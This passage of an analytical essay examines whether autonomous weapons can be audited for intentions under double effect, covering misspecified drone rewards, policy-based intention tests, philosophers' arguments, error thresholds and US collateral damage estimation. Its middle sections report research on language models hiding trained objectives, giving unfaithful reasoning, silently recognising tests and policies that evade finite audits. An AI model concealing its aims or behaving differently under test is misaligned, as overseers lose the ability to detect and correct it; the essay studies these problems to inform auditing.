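A harmless-looking reward can also encourage harm. Suppose engineers who want to stop the rocket fire on the town reward a drone for every hour of silence after its strike. Many of the launcher crews grew up in the district, and when a building collapses on their neighbours, crews all over the district stop firing to dig. Civilian deaths therefore lengthen the silence and increase the drone's reward. The reward function has no term for civilians, so an auditor reading it would see a sensible measure of military success.

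### Changing the situation

An auditor can also infer a system's aims from its behaviour. Cano Córdoba and colleagues do this with a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each consequence of each action, and the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in every situation. For a given harm, their software calculates the agent's probability of causing it, along with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could have achieved. It then derives two numbers:

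- *Scope of agency = highest probability − lowest probability*
- *Intention quotient = (agent's probability − lowest probability) ÷ (highest probability − lowest probability)*

The scope of agency measures how much the agent could influence the outcome. The intention quotient measures how close the agent came to doing everything it could to cause the harm. The method finds evidence of intention only when both are high.

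They tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The car's intention quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, because it could have done little to change the outcome. So they generated similar collisions with different road conditions, visibility and pedestrian behaviour, some of which gave the car more control. They set the threshold for scope of agency at 0.5. A quotient above 0.75 counted as evidence of intention, and one below 0.25 as evidence of its absence. After 21 scenarios, including the original, the car's quotient was 0.86, which counted as evidence that it intended to hit the pedestrian. A second car's quotient was still 0.53 at their limit of 100 scenarios, and a third car's was 0.14 after 26.

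This method cannot test for double effect on its own, because it doesn't distinguish a means from a side effect. Suppose the tactical commander can either order a strike that has a 90% chance of killing residents or keep her aircraft at base. The strike is the option most likely to kill them, so her intention quotient is 1 and her scope of agency is 0.9. Under this method, those scores would be evidence that she intended the deaths, even if they were a side effect. Varying the scenario automatically would not correct this, because Cano Córdoba and colleagues keep only variations that still end in the harm. A double-effect audit also needs situations in which the harm occurs without the military gain, or the gain without the harm.

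This example compares two drones using invented scores. One earns 10 points for destroying a working launcher. The other earns a point for each hour of silence. Destroying a working launcher brings 10 hours, and collapsing an occupied building brings another 6. Either drone loses 1 point for firing a missile. A missile from the west collapses the apartment block, whether or not it destroys the launcher, while one from the east leaves the block standing. The more reliable direction is certain to destroy the launcher, and the other has a 90% chance. Each drone takes the option with the highest expected score, and the table lists that score followed by the next highest.

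| Situation | Drone rewarded for launchers | Drone rewarded for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Residents at home, west more reliable | West (9, 8) | West (15, 8) |
| Residents away, west more reliable | West (9, 8) | West (9, 8) |
| Residents at home, east more reliable | East (9, 8) | West (14, 9) |
| Residents away, east more reliable | East (9, 8) | East (9, 8) |
| Residents at home, launcher already broken | No strike (0, −1) | West (5, 0) |

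Checking whether the drone still attacks when the building is empty does not show which drone is aiming at the deaths. Both still attack from the west, because destroying the launcher is reason enough. But when the eastern approach is more reliable, the silence drone attacks from the west if the residents are at home and from the east if they are away, so the deaths determine its choice. It also strikes a broken launcher, where the only military gain comes through the deaths. Subtracting 4 points whenever an occupied building collapses would not change any of the silence drone's choices in the table.

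The auditor has to change what the drone detects. If its network has learned that cars parked outside mean people inside, evacuating the residents but leaving their cars will not change its behaviour. The auditor might then conclude that the deaths don't affect the drone's choice. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that a policy does not reveal what the agent believes about the world.

A single failed test can show that a drone's choice depends on civilian deaths, but passing any finite number of tests cannot rule this out. For any list of test situations, a policy could act like the launcher drone in all of them and like the silence drone everywhere else. Training could produce a policy that evades tests in this way. If collapses silence crews only where the crews are local, the drone may learn to seek collapses only there, and tests in a district where the crews are not local would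 miss this. Testing a random sample of situations can put a likely upper limit on how common such behaviour is, but only in conditions like those sampled.

An auditor could check every situation in a small enough model, such as the car simulation, which had about 120,000 states. The result would still apply only to the model, and the auditor would miss the silence drone's motive if the model left out where the crews come from. If the agent is a neural network, the auditor must first translate it into a policy for the model, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues do not give an efficient way to do that.

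### Reading a system's stated reasons

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered asking a black box to state its intentions, but objected that the verifier would be relying on its honesty. The same objection applies to the reasoning that language models can write out before they answer, even though it seems to show their aims directly. Recent evidence on whether such reasoning can be trusted, and on reading the internal activity of neural networks, comes from studies of language models, not weapons. It bears most directly on decision-support systems built on such models, since a network that steers a drone from camera images may not write any reasoning.

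Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by inserting mistakes into the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When a cue changed the answer, models trained to reason at length acknowledged its influence much more reliably than other models. The improvement is encouraging, but it started from a low rate of acknowledgement. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that when reasoning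 models relied on hints, they mentioned them less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that leading models sometimes produce unfaithful reasoning even in response to ordinary questions with no planted cues.

In a targeting audit, an omission may be more dangerous than a false statement. A system that recommends the western approach because it is "more reliable" may be right about reliability but leave out the effect of the deaths. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research finding that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. The auditor can check for such omissions with the situations in the table. If the recommendation changes when the residents leave, but the residents don't appear in the stated reasons, those reasons are incomplete.

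Written reasoning is still useful. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) call it the most informative signal currently available for monitoring, but they expect it to deteriorate. Their report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Loss of Oversight*, draws on interviews with 25 experts. There are already signs of deterioration. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

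### Looking for hidden aims inside a network

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an auditor can find an aim that a model has been trained to hide. The researchers gave each of several versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with public weights, one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They then trained the models not to confess, which produced 56 models to audit. The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right.

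With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a helper model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, which raised success to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity did worse than the best outside methods. One of them, which adjusted that activity to make the model more honest, reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the models admitted to faults they did not have.

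The results also depended on how the hidden behaviour was trained. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and then from penalties for confessing, and the average success rate across tools for this group was 22.2%. An auditor who did not know a weapon's training history would not know which rate to expect. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely during training.

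Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator had to work out what to look for, and they observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of one. Someone auditing a weapon for double effect would have the advantage of starting with a hypothesis, namely that expected civilian deaths make the weapon more likely to attack. In an earlier exercise that the paper describes, three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a language model.

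Newer tools translate a network's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one model to describe the activity and a second to reconstruct it from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised a test without saying so. This matters because a system that recognises a test may act differently in it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the descriptions could be wrong, but other methods supported this finding.

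Auditors can also compare a network before and after its final training. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this neuron by neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. This method requires the weights of both versions, which a military buyer would have to obtain from the manufacturer.

None of these tools can read a system's intentions as completely as a white box would allow. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks fully to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Its working monitors use tools that describe internal activity in words, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). AISI's *Will it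 become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems. But Taylor and colleagues judge that the more advanced methods of reading internal activity are not mature enough for broad safety-critical use, and choosing whom a weapon attacks is such a use.

For now, these tools are more useful for suggesting what to test than for certifying a weapon. In one group of AuditBench models with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. With a tool that showed regulation-related patterns in the models' internal activity, the investigator found it in 8 of 16, because the patterns prompted questions about AI policy until the bias appeared in the answers. A similar pattern linked to occupied buildings would give an auditor a reason to test a drone with the residents at home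 and then away, though it would not prove that the drone seeks civilian deaths.

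## Whether a weapon can intend, and whose intentions count

Testing the silence drone with the residents at home and then away can show that their deaths affect what it does. Philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to an intention, and about whether a weapon's intentions matter when the people who built and launched it have their own.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, three philosophers, argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons would be objectionable however good they became. Most earlier critics had pointed to faults that engineers might repair, such as unreliable target recognition, or had used arguments that would count equally against driverless cars. Purves and his colleagues wanted an objection with neither weakness, and they offered two. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the first as a short argument:

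1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

For the second premise, Purves and his colleagues relied on philosophers such as John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that however subtle a code of conduct is, applying it mechanically will sometimes seem wrong. They left open whether judgement instead needs consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts to each other, because they thought a programmed computer could have none of these.

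The first premise is now harder to defend. *Should we stop killer robots?* already objected that a machine could infer its own principles from sample cases, and language models now give moral verdicts on unfamiliar cases without having been given a complete list of rules. A defender could reply that a trained network is still a finite set of numbers and instructions, and so a kind of code. The first premise holds if "code" is read that broadly, but McDowell then no longer supports the other premise, because he was writing about rules that people could draw up and apply, which tells us little about what every possible computation can do.

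Their other objection doesn't depend on machines giving wrong answers:

1. Anyone who decides matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons.
2. An autonomous weapon cannot act for moral reasons, even if it always does what a good soldier would do.
3. Therefore there is something wrong with letting it make such decisions, even if it gets every case right.

Dombrovszki (2021) points out in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* that just war theory traditionally requires those who take a country to war to act with right intention. Purves and his colleagues extend this requirement to everything a soldier does on the battlefield. They imagine a sociopath who takes no pleasure in hurting people but never treats the harm as a reason to hold back. He joins the army of a country defending itself against invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills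 scores of enemy soldiers while respecting distinction and proportionality. They argue that anyone troubled by sending him to war should also be troubled by sending a machine.

The sociopath could fly the tactical commander's mission and satisfy double effect. He wants to destroy the launcher because somebody ordered him to, and the residents' deaths are not part of his plan. Purves and his colleagues demand a good intention, but double effect only rules out certain bad ones, so engineers could implement every clause of it without answering their objection.

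They accept that other considerations can outweigh it. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes their example of a conflict where autonomous weapons would cut civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000, which they think might well override the lack of right reasons. *Should we stop killer robots?* tests the objection with a closer comparison, between a soldier of sound moral judgement who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a weapon with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. It is hard to prefer the soldier merely because his reasons are better.

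The objection may also apply to driverless cars, since they sometimes have to choose whom to hit. Purves and his colleagues reply that cars are built for a peaceful purpose and will make lethal decisions only rarely. Dombrovszki answers that fighters are legitimate targets, so the comparison should include only accidental killings of civilians, where the gap between cars and weapons is small. But Purves and his colleagues object even to the sociopath, who kills only enemy soldiers, so their objection does not depend on civilian deaths.

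### Respect for the enemy

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) places the wrong of autonomous targeting in the relationship between the attacker and the people attacked. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that when we intentionally do something to another person, even in war, we must treat them as a subject who could recognise the attitude behind it. An attacker who respects the launcher's crew has to acknowledge them as people and recognise what makes them liable to attack, and nobody does this if the drone selects them.

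Sparrow himself sees a problem with this. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away probably doesn't know whom she will kill, and a landmine kills whoever treads on it. If the officer can still respect her enemies, perhaps a commander who launches a drone can too. Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering but is wrong because it expresses contempt, and societies partly decide what expresses contempt. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots licensed to kill, and takes it as evidence of a widespread belief that killing people by robot treats them like vermin.

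Another reading is that people dislike such weapons mainly because they expect them to malfunction. Sparrow admits that his case is weaker than many critics would want, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty banning the weapons. His objection also has little to do with side effects. It applies to killing the crew even if every resident has left the apartment block, so no test concerning the residents could answer it.

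### Does intention decide what is permissible?

Judith Jarvis Thomson rejected the assumption behind this dispute, that whether an attack is permissible depends on the attacker's intention. She imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory that stands near a children's hospital. She thought it would be very strange to tell him that the answer depends on the intention with which he would drop the bombs. In her view, he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the likely deaths.

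T. M. Scanlon argued that defenders of double effect confuse whether an act is permissible with whether the agent reasoned well in choosing it. He could still condemn terror bombing because he held that the special permission to use deadly force in war covers only attacks expected to bring a military advantage, such as the destruction of weapons. He did not count frightening a population by killing some of its members as such an advantage.

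On this view, when the terror commander moves his aim point to the launcher, his strike is permissible if the tactical commander's would have been. We may think him wicked and take him off duty, but that doesn't make the strike impermissible. Many people find this hard to accept. Dombrovszki reproduces an example that Purves and his colleagues borrowed to show that an aim can change the nature of an act. Giving Mary flowers is generous if the aim is to cheer her up, but spiteful if the aim is to make her boyfriend jealous. Thomson could agree and still hold that the spiteful giver was allowed to give Mary flowers.

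The two drones show how much of the means test would still apply. When the western approach is more reliable, both drones take it, so Thomson and Scanlon would judge the two attacks alike. When the eastern approach is more reliable and the residents are at home, the silence drone still attacks from the west. That attack kills people and is less likely to hit the launcher, so it is wrong whatever the drone's purpose. Firing on a broken launcher is wrong for a similar reason.

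Scanlon also allowed that an agent's intentions help us predict what it will do, so an auditor who discovers what drives the silence drone has good reason to ground it, even if its next attack would happen to be acceptable.

### The weapon as a tool

Heller denies that autonomous weapons decide anything. They carry out targeting rules that people have given them, such as a rule to fire when a camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95% and otherwise to keep searching. Whoever chose which kinds of people and objects the weapon will attack made the decision to kill.

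The ICRC objected that someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which target it will attack, where or when, and so does not apply her intention to each attack. Heller replies that armed forces have long attacked without knowing the specific target. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can seek out any submarine within range, and soldiers direct barrage fire at an area instead of a particular target. The torpedo example favors Heller's argument because, as Sparrow notes, anti-submarine warfare involves few civilian targets, and attacking without a specific target in mind is more dangerous in a crowded district.

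Even two of the philosophers behind the right-reasons argument later saw some force in the tool view. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human combatant does the killing. In a passage Heller quotes, they doubt that a weapon could break the relationship between its user and its target unless it were a full moral agent. They still oppose the use of autonomous weapons.

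Dombrovszki thinks the commander's intentions are enough, and adds that critics have overlooked the developers' intentions. Armies want a weapon that follows directions precisely, so Dombrovszki sees its likeness to the sociopath as an advantage.

This works well for some versions of the running case. The tactical commander sends a launcher drone to search the district. The terror commander sends an identical drone on the same night because he knows that the launchers there stand beside people's homes. An auditor who examined only the drones would miss the difference in the commanders' intentions, which is the one fact that matters for double effect.

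The silence drone is a harder case for the tool view. Heller holds that even the most sophisticated weapon still gives effect to its operator's intentions, but this drone gives effect to a badly chosen reward. Its engineers wanted the rockets to stop, and the commander wanted the launcher destroyed. Nobody wanted the residents dead, yet the drone flew in from the west because they were at home and their deaths would lengthen the pause in rocket fire. We can accuse the engineers of carelessness, but everyone involved passes the intention test.

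In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus finds that some of the usual arguments fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones. He thinks the current problem with autonomous weapons is their unpredictability. This is also the weak point of the tool view, because a commander can hardly intend what her weapon does if she has little idea what it will do.

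The people behind a weapon don't always share an aim either. An engineer might choose the reward for silence because he knows that crews stop firing to dig out their neighbours. If he tells nobody, he is a terror bomber even though the commander who launches the drone is a tactical bomber.

### Intention without a mind

On a functional view, a system intends an outcome if the outcome plays the right part in selecting its actions, whether or not the system feels or understands anything. The definitions by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ward and colleagues both allow this. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord need something like it too, because the intentions in their program are formulas. Yet they say double effect differs from maximising good results because it makes "purely mental intentions" crucial.

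In the functional sense, the silence drone intends the residents' deaths and the launcher drone does not. If the residents were certain to die anyway, the launcher drone would have just as much reason to attack, while the silence drone would lose part of its reason.

A system that compares two approaches and picks one because it would kill more people has enough of an intention for the means test, which concerns how the harm contributes to the attack. It doesn't follow that anyone could blame or punish the drone. A landmine doesn't have even this kind of intention, because it has no alternatives and so nothing could make a difference to its choice. Sparrow mentions landmines, which "decide" when to explode from the pressure on a sensor, as the simplest case on a spectrum of autonomy.

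An audit needs both the functional view and the tool view because each reveals failures the other misses. Examining only the weapon would miss the terror commander with his launcher drone, while examining only the people would miss the silence drone used by a decent commander.

Passing the functional test is also weak evidence in a weapon's favour. The launcher drone will bring down a building with its residents at home to raise its chance of success from 90% to certainty, because its score doesn't count them. It is like the sociopath Purves and his colleagues describe, but without the rules of proportionality that he obeyed. Frank Richards risked his life by shouting a warning into a cellar before throwing a bomb. Engineers could make a drone safer for residents by programming it to give warnings or accept a worse angle, but the means test alone would never require this.

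### Soldiers as they are

Heller thinks critics compare weapons with a soldier who does not exist, someone who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. He cites decades of psychological research on how far real people fall short of this in danger and uncertainty. He adds that very few soldiers in a firefight think about what it means to take a life, because most want to survive. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, makes a similar argument in reply directly to Purves and his colleagues, that autonomous weapons can be morally preferable because soldiers do not always act as they should.

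This reply can be fairly tested on the commander who volunteers to destroy the launcher because he wants people in the block dead. An army that sends him cannot reasonably object that a drone sent to destroy the launcher lacks good reasons, when his are so bad. If both would fire the same missile from the same direction, the drone is at least no worse than he is.

Still, the comparison doesn't show that reasons are unimportant. Purves and his colleagues accept that some sociopaths will get past the recruiters, but object to a policy of deploying large numbers of them. Heller concedes that nobody can refute the view that death by machine is dehumanising and that avoiding it matters more than avoiding mistaken killings, though he expects most people to reject it.

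### A known rate of error

Weapons that use biometric devices to identify their targets depend on probabilistic matching, so they will sometimes match the wrong person. Mark Swiatek argues that using them requires deliberately targeting non-combatants as a statistical necessity. He thinks this may violate the requirement of right intention, even though deliberately killing a few civilians in this way might seem better than killing many by accident.

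A hypothetical drone hunts launcher crews who are on foot, with the 5% error rate from the earlier example. Soldiers doing the same job make mistakes 20% of the time. The drone attacks anyone whose match score is above a threshold, which its operators can raise, and each attack kills one person. All the figures here are invented.

| | Attacks | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Civilian share |
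|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Drone, lower threshold | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Drone, higher threshold | 900 | 880 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Extra attacks at the lower threshold | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30% |

Each of the 50 deaths looks like an accident on its own, since the commander had good grounds to expect that the drone had found a fighter. Over the whole campaign, though, the deaths are entirely foreseeable, because she knows that people will die by mistake even though she cannot know who. If the errors are independent, the chance of completing 1,000 attacks without one is 0.95 to the power of 1,000, which is far less than one in a billion billion.

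Deaths from mistaken identity also differ somewhat from the side effects in the launcher case. The residents of the apartment block die because they are near the target, whereas a man whom the drone mistakes for a fighter is the target. The drone steers towards him, and the attack succeeds only if it hits him. The attack on this man is intended, but the fact that it is an attack on a civilian is not, as when a soldier shoots a farmer in an honest mistake. The result of a program that tests for means by deletion therefore depends on what it deletes. If it deletes the man, the attack has no object left, but if it deletes only the fact that he is a civilian, the program will detect no problem.

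Swiatek argues that the deaths are part of the plan. But "necessary" can mean unavoidable or needed to achieve the goal, and the errors are necessary only in the first sense. If the drone had recognised all 50 civilians and left them alone, it would still have killed 950 fighters. If a free update removed the errors, the tactical commander would install it, but the terror commander would refuse if he thought that random killings were breaking people's morale. A commander who refused an update because it cost money wouldn't intend the deaths, but he would fail Walzer's demand to accept costs to reduce such deaths.

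The errors come closest to being part of the plan when someone sets the threshold. Lowering it adds 100 attacks, which kill 70 fighters and 30 civilians. The civilian deaths are still not a means, because they don't help kill the fighters. But whoever lowered the threshold knowingly accepted those deaths in order to kill more fighters, and the 5% average obscures the 30% error rate among the added attacks. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and a 30% chance of being wrong is hard to describe as anything but doubt.

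Human armies face the same problem when they know their own error rates. If foreseeing errors made them deliberate, a general who sent out the soldiers in the table would be deliberately killing 200 civilians. Machines differ because someone can set their threshold to a number and because identical drones repeat the same mistakes. Sparrow mentions that it is hard to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. A soldier who has shot a man carrying a pipe may hesitate when he sees another, but a fleet of drones will keep shooting people with pipes until somebody changes the software.

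Sparrow rejects the human average as a standard. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot defend himself by saying that others kill three. This objection doesn't apply to honest mistakes, but it does affect how the drone compares with soldiers. If 150 of the soldiers' 200 victims died through malice or carelessness, careful soldiers would have killed 50, the same number as the drone.

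Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of weapons with known error rates without simply counting lives. They compare such a weapon to an antimalarial drug that causes hallucinations in some patients. One patient's hallucinations don't show whether the drug is acceptable, so regulators have to look at the rate across everyone who takes it. Similarly, a weapon that attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants could be acceptable. The victims' rights would still count, but Simpson and Müller use a distinction from Thomson to say that the attacks might permissibly infringe those rights without violating them.

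Unlike patients, who take the drug for their own benefit, civilians don't ask for drones. Simpson and Müller reply by comparing the weapon to a dam that protects a valley from floods but might burst. The villagers benefit if the dam lowers their overall risk of drowning. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapon put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. The second condition needs some interpretation, because raising the threshold until the drone never fires would remove the risk.

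They also require that the policy be justifiable to each person at risk, so a low average error rate is not enough. Suppose 10,000 civilians live in the district and the soldiers' 200 mistakes fall evenly, giving everyone a 2% risk of death. The drone kills only 50, but 40 of them are among the 1,000 building workers, who often carry pipes. Their risk has doubled to 4%, while everyone else's has fallen to about 0.1%. Simpson and Müller reject policies like this, which raise some people's risk to lower the total.

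They also assume in their comparison that soldiers would otherwise carry out the attacks. If drones are so cheap and safe for their users that a commander orders 5,000 attacks instead of 1,000, a 5% error rate kills 250 civilians, more than the soldiers would have. Sparrow makes a related point about civilians who say they would rather face drones than troops. Their preference may be rational, but it is a poor sort of consent because they are choosing between two threats from the same attacker.

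### What engineers would have to build

The positions differ sharply on whether a weapon needs an encoded intention test.

| Position | Role of an encoded intention test |
|---|---|
| Weapons must act for the right reasons | Beside the point, since a weapon that passes still has no moral reasons |
| Killing by machine is disrespectful | Beside the point, since the objection covers lawful targets too |
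| Intention does not decide permissibility | Useful before deployment, to predict harmful attacks |
| The weapon is a tool | Useful for checking that the weapon does what its users intend, but no substitute for examining the users |
| Weapons have functional intentions, and double effect applies to them | Necessary |

Even where the test is necessary, it doesn't have to run before every strike. Engineers could use it during development to find and remove rewards like the silence drone's. A commander can also restrict where the weapon goes, for example to a district where only the launcher crews remain and there are no civilians whose deaths the drone could aim at. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes Burri's 2018 argument that a weapon needn't be a sophisticated moral reasoner if a conscientious officer uses it only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make an attack permissible.

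An intention test would not protect the 50 people whom the other drone mistook for fighters, because neither the drone nor its commander was trying to kill civilians. Engineers can reduce those deaths only by improving recognition, accounting for the extra attacks when they set the threshold, and measuring the error rate separately for groups such as the building workers.

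## Estimating civilian harm before an attack

The launcher drone will bring down an occupied building because its score doesn't include harm to the residents. To include it, engineers first need a prediction of how many people an attack would harm. Armed forces already make such predictions for planned strikes, using a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The US version appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that replaced a 2012 edition.

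### From a target to a number

The instruction is built around five questions:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

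Analysts work through up to five levels. At each of the first four, they draw a hazard area around the target and look for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can usually stop. Otherwise they move to the next level, which shrinks the area by restricting how the attack may be carried out.

- Level 1 uses an area large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory. The analyst also confirms that the target is valid, and checks whether civilians use it too and whether hitting it could release toxic chemicals or cause a flood.
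- Level 2 assumes a precision-guided weapon.
- Level 3 assumes a particular weapon.
- Level 4 considers how the neighbouring buildings are constructed and usually restricts how the weapon detonates.
- Level 5 estimates the number of casualties.

Each restriction can make the mission more likely to fail or put the attacking force in more danger. Under the instruction, commanders are to balance these risks against the risk to civilians, but neither it nor Walzer gives a formula for doing so.

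The launcher is so close to the apartment block that no restriction clears the hazard area. The analyst therefore reaches level 5 and applies this formula:

*Casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)*

The number of people comes from a regional table with separate entries for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the building is. The analyst adds any known human shields and any specialist forecasts for floods or toxic releases, then rounds up.

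Suppose the bomb would affect 5,000 square feet of the block and the casualty factor is 1. If the table gives 2 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 0.8 by day, the estimate is 10 casualties at night and 4 by day. The formula doesn't separate deaths from injuries, but the examples below treat every casualty as a death.

### The rise and removal of the casualty cap

Under the 2015 edition, the analyst compared this estimate with a casualty cap, which US forces called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The president or the defence secretary could set the cap for an operation, and if they didn't, the commander responsible for the region could. With a cap of five, the strike on the launcher would have been rated "low" with the restriction "Day attack only". If the daytime estimate had also been above five, the strike would have been rated "high" and needed approval from the defence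 secretary or the president, unless they had delegated the decision.

At level 5, "low" means only that the estimate does not exceed the cap. Lowering the cap to zero would change the daytime strike's rating to "high" without changing the danger to the residents.

The trade publication Defense Daily traces the cap to 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan. A US drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around him weren't civilians. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, said that US Central Command held a conference a few months later to set numbers in advance, mainly so that commanders could answer lawyers and other doubters. The cap in Iraq in 2003 was 30, and during much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets.

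Commanders could exceed the cap with permission, which was sometimes easy to get. Gersten later helped run the air campaign against Islamic State. He recalled waking the head of Central Command to ask for a cap of 15, and said his superior told him every time to do what he thought best.

The Pentagon removed the cap from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not been "either effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replied that without a cap or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths they will accept. Chris Woods, director of the monitoring group Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower caps led to less civilian harm, but the article gives no figures. Retired general David Deptula argued that a cap of zero prolonged the campaign and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Woods and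 Deptula could both be right, since a low cap might reduce the deaths in each strike but lengthen the campaign.

Some strikes still had to be referred to higher authority after the cap was removed. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), on targeting, a strike goes to the defence secretary or the president if the expected harm exceeds the regional command's criteria for sensitive targets. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites a July 2024 edition of the instruction and still includes all five levels in a course of about 40 hours.

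### Why the number does not settle legality

An estimate of four deaths answers only the fourth of the five questions. The estimate is the same whether the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town or has a broken axle and no rockets, but destroying it brings a much greater military advantage in the first case. A strike rated "low" for expected civilian harm could therefore break the proportionality rule if the advantage is small enough, and one rated "high" could be lawful, because governments may set caps below what the law allows, for example to reassure an ally.

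The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting publication states that a decision to strike cannot rest solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process" or on casualty estimates. Their 2015 instruction warns analysts and commanders not to treat the estimates as "ground truth" or an exact science. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), similarly describes the estimation method as a decision-support tool and not a restrictive framework.

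### Three deaths on average

Suppose that many residents have fled the district since the last salvo. The analyst now thinks there is a 70% chance that the block is empty and a 30% chance that ten people are at home, all of whom would die in the strike. The mean is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3 deaths, but the strike will kill either nobody or ten people.

Whether the strike passes a cap of five depends on which number the analyst compares with the cap.

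| Number compared with the cap | Deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome | 0 | Passes |
| Mean | 3 | Passes |
| Worst case | 10 | Exceeds the cap |

The rule could instead cap the chance of killing more than five people. That chance is 30%, so the strike would pass under a limit of one in three but fail under a limit of one in ten.

The level 5 formula has no entry for the probability that residents are at home. If a building has ten residents and that probability is 0.3, an analyst could enter ten, or multiply by 0.3 first and enter three. The tables in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction favor ten because they use standard maximum densities, but analysts may substitute recent observations of how people use a building. Programmers would have to choose one method, and an auditor who found only a "3" in the log couldn't tell whether it meant three people who were certainly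 at home or ten who might be.

Capping the worst case would not work either, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that a crowd is sheltering in a building, so almost every strike near one would go to a higher commander. The mean is more useful for a whole campaign. Ten independent strikes like this one would kill 30 people on average, with a 97% chance that at least one would kill ten. Yet each strike would pass the cap if analysts used its mean.

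These numbers don't measure whether the attacker could find out more. If a drone can circle until its sensors establish whether anyone is home, the 30% becomes either 0% or 100%. In seven cases out of ten, the strike can go ahead without killing any residents, and in the other three, a commander can decide knowing that ten people are inside. Article 57 requires this precaution if it is feasible, even when the mean is already below the cap.

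### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction lists several exclusions that matter for the strike on the launcher:

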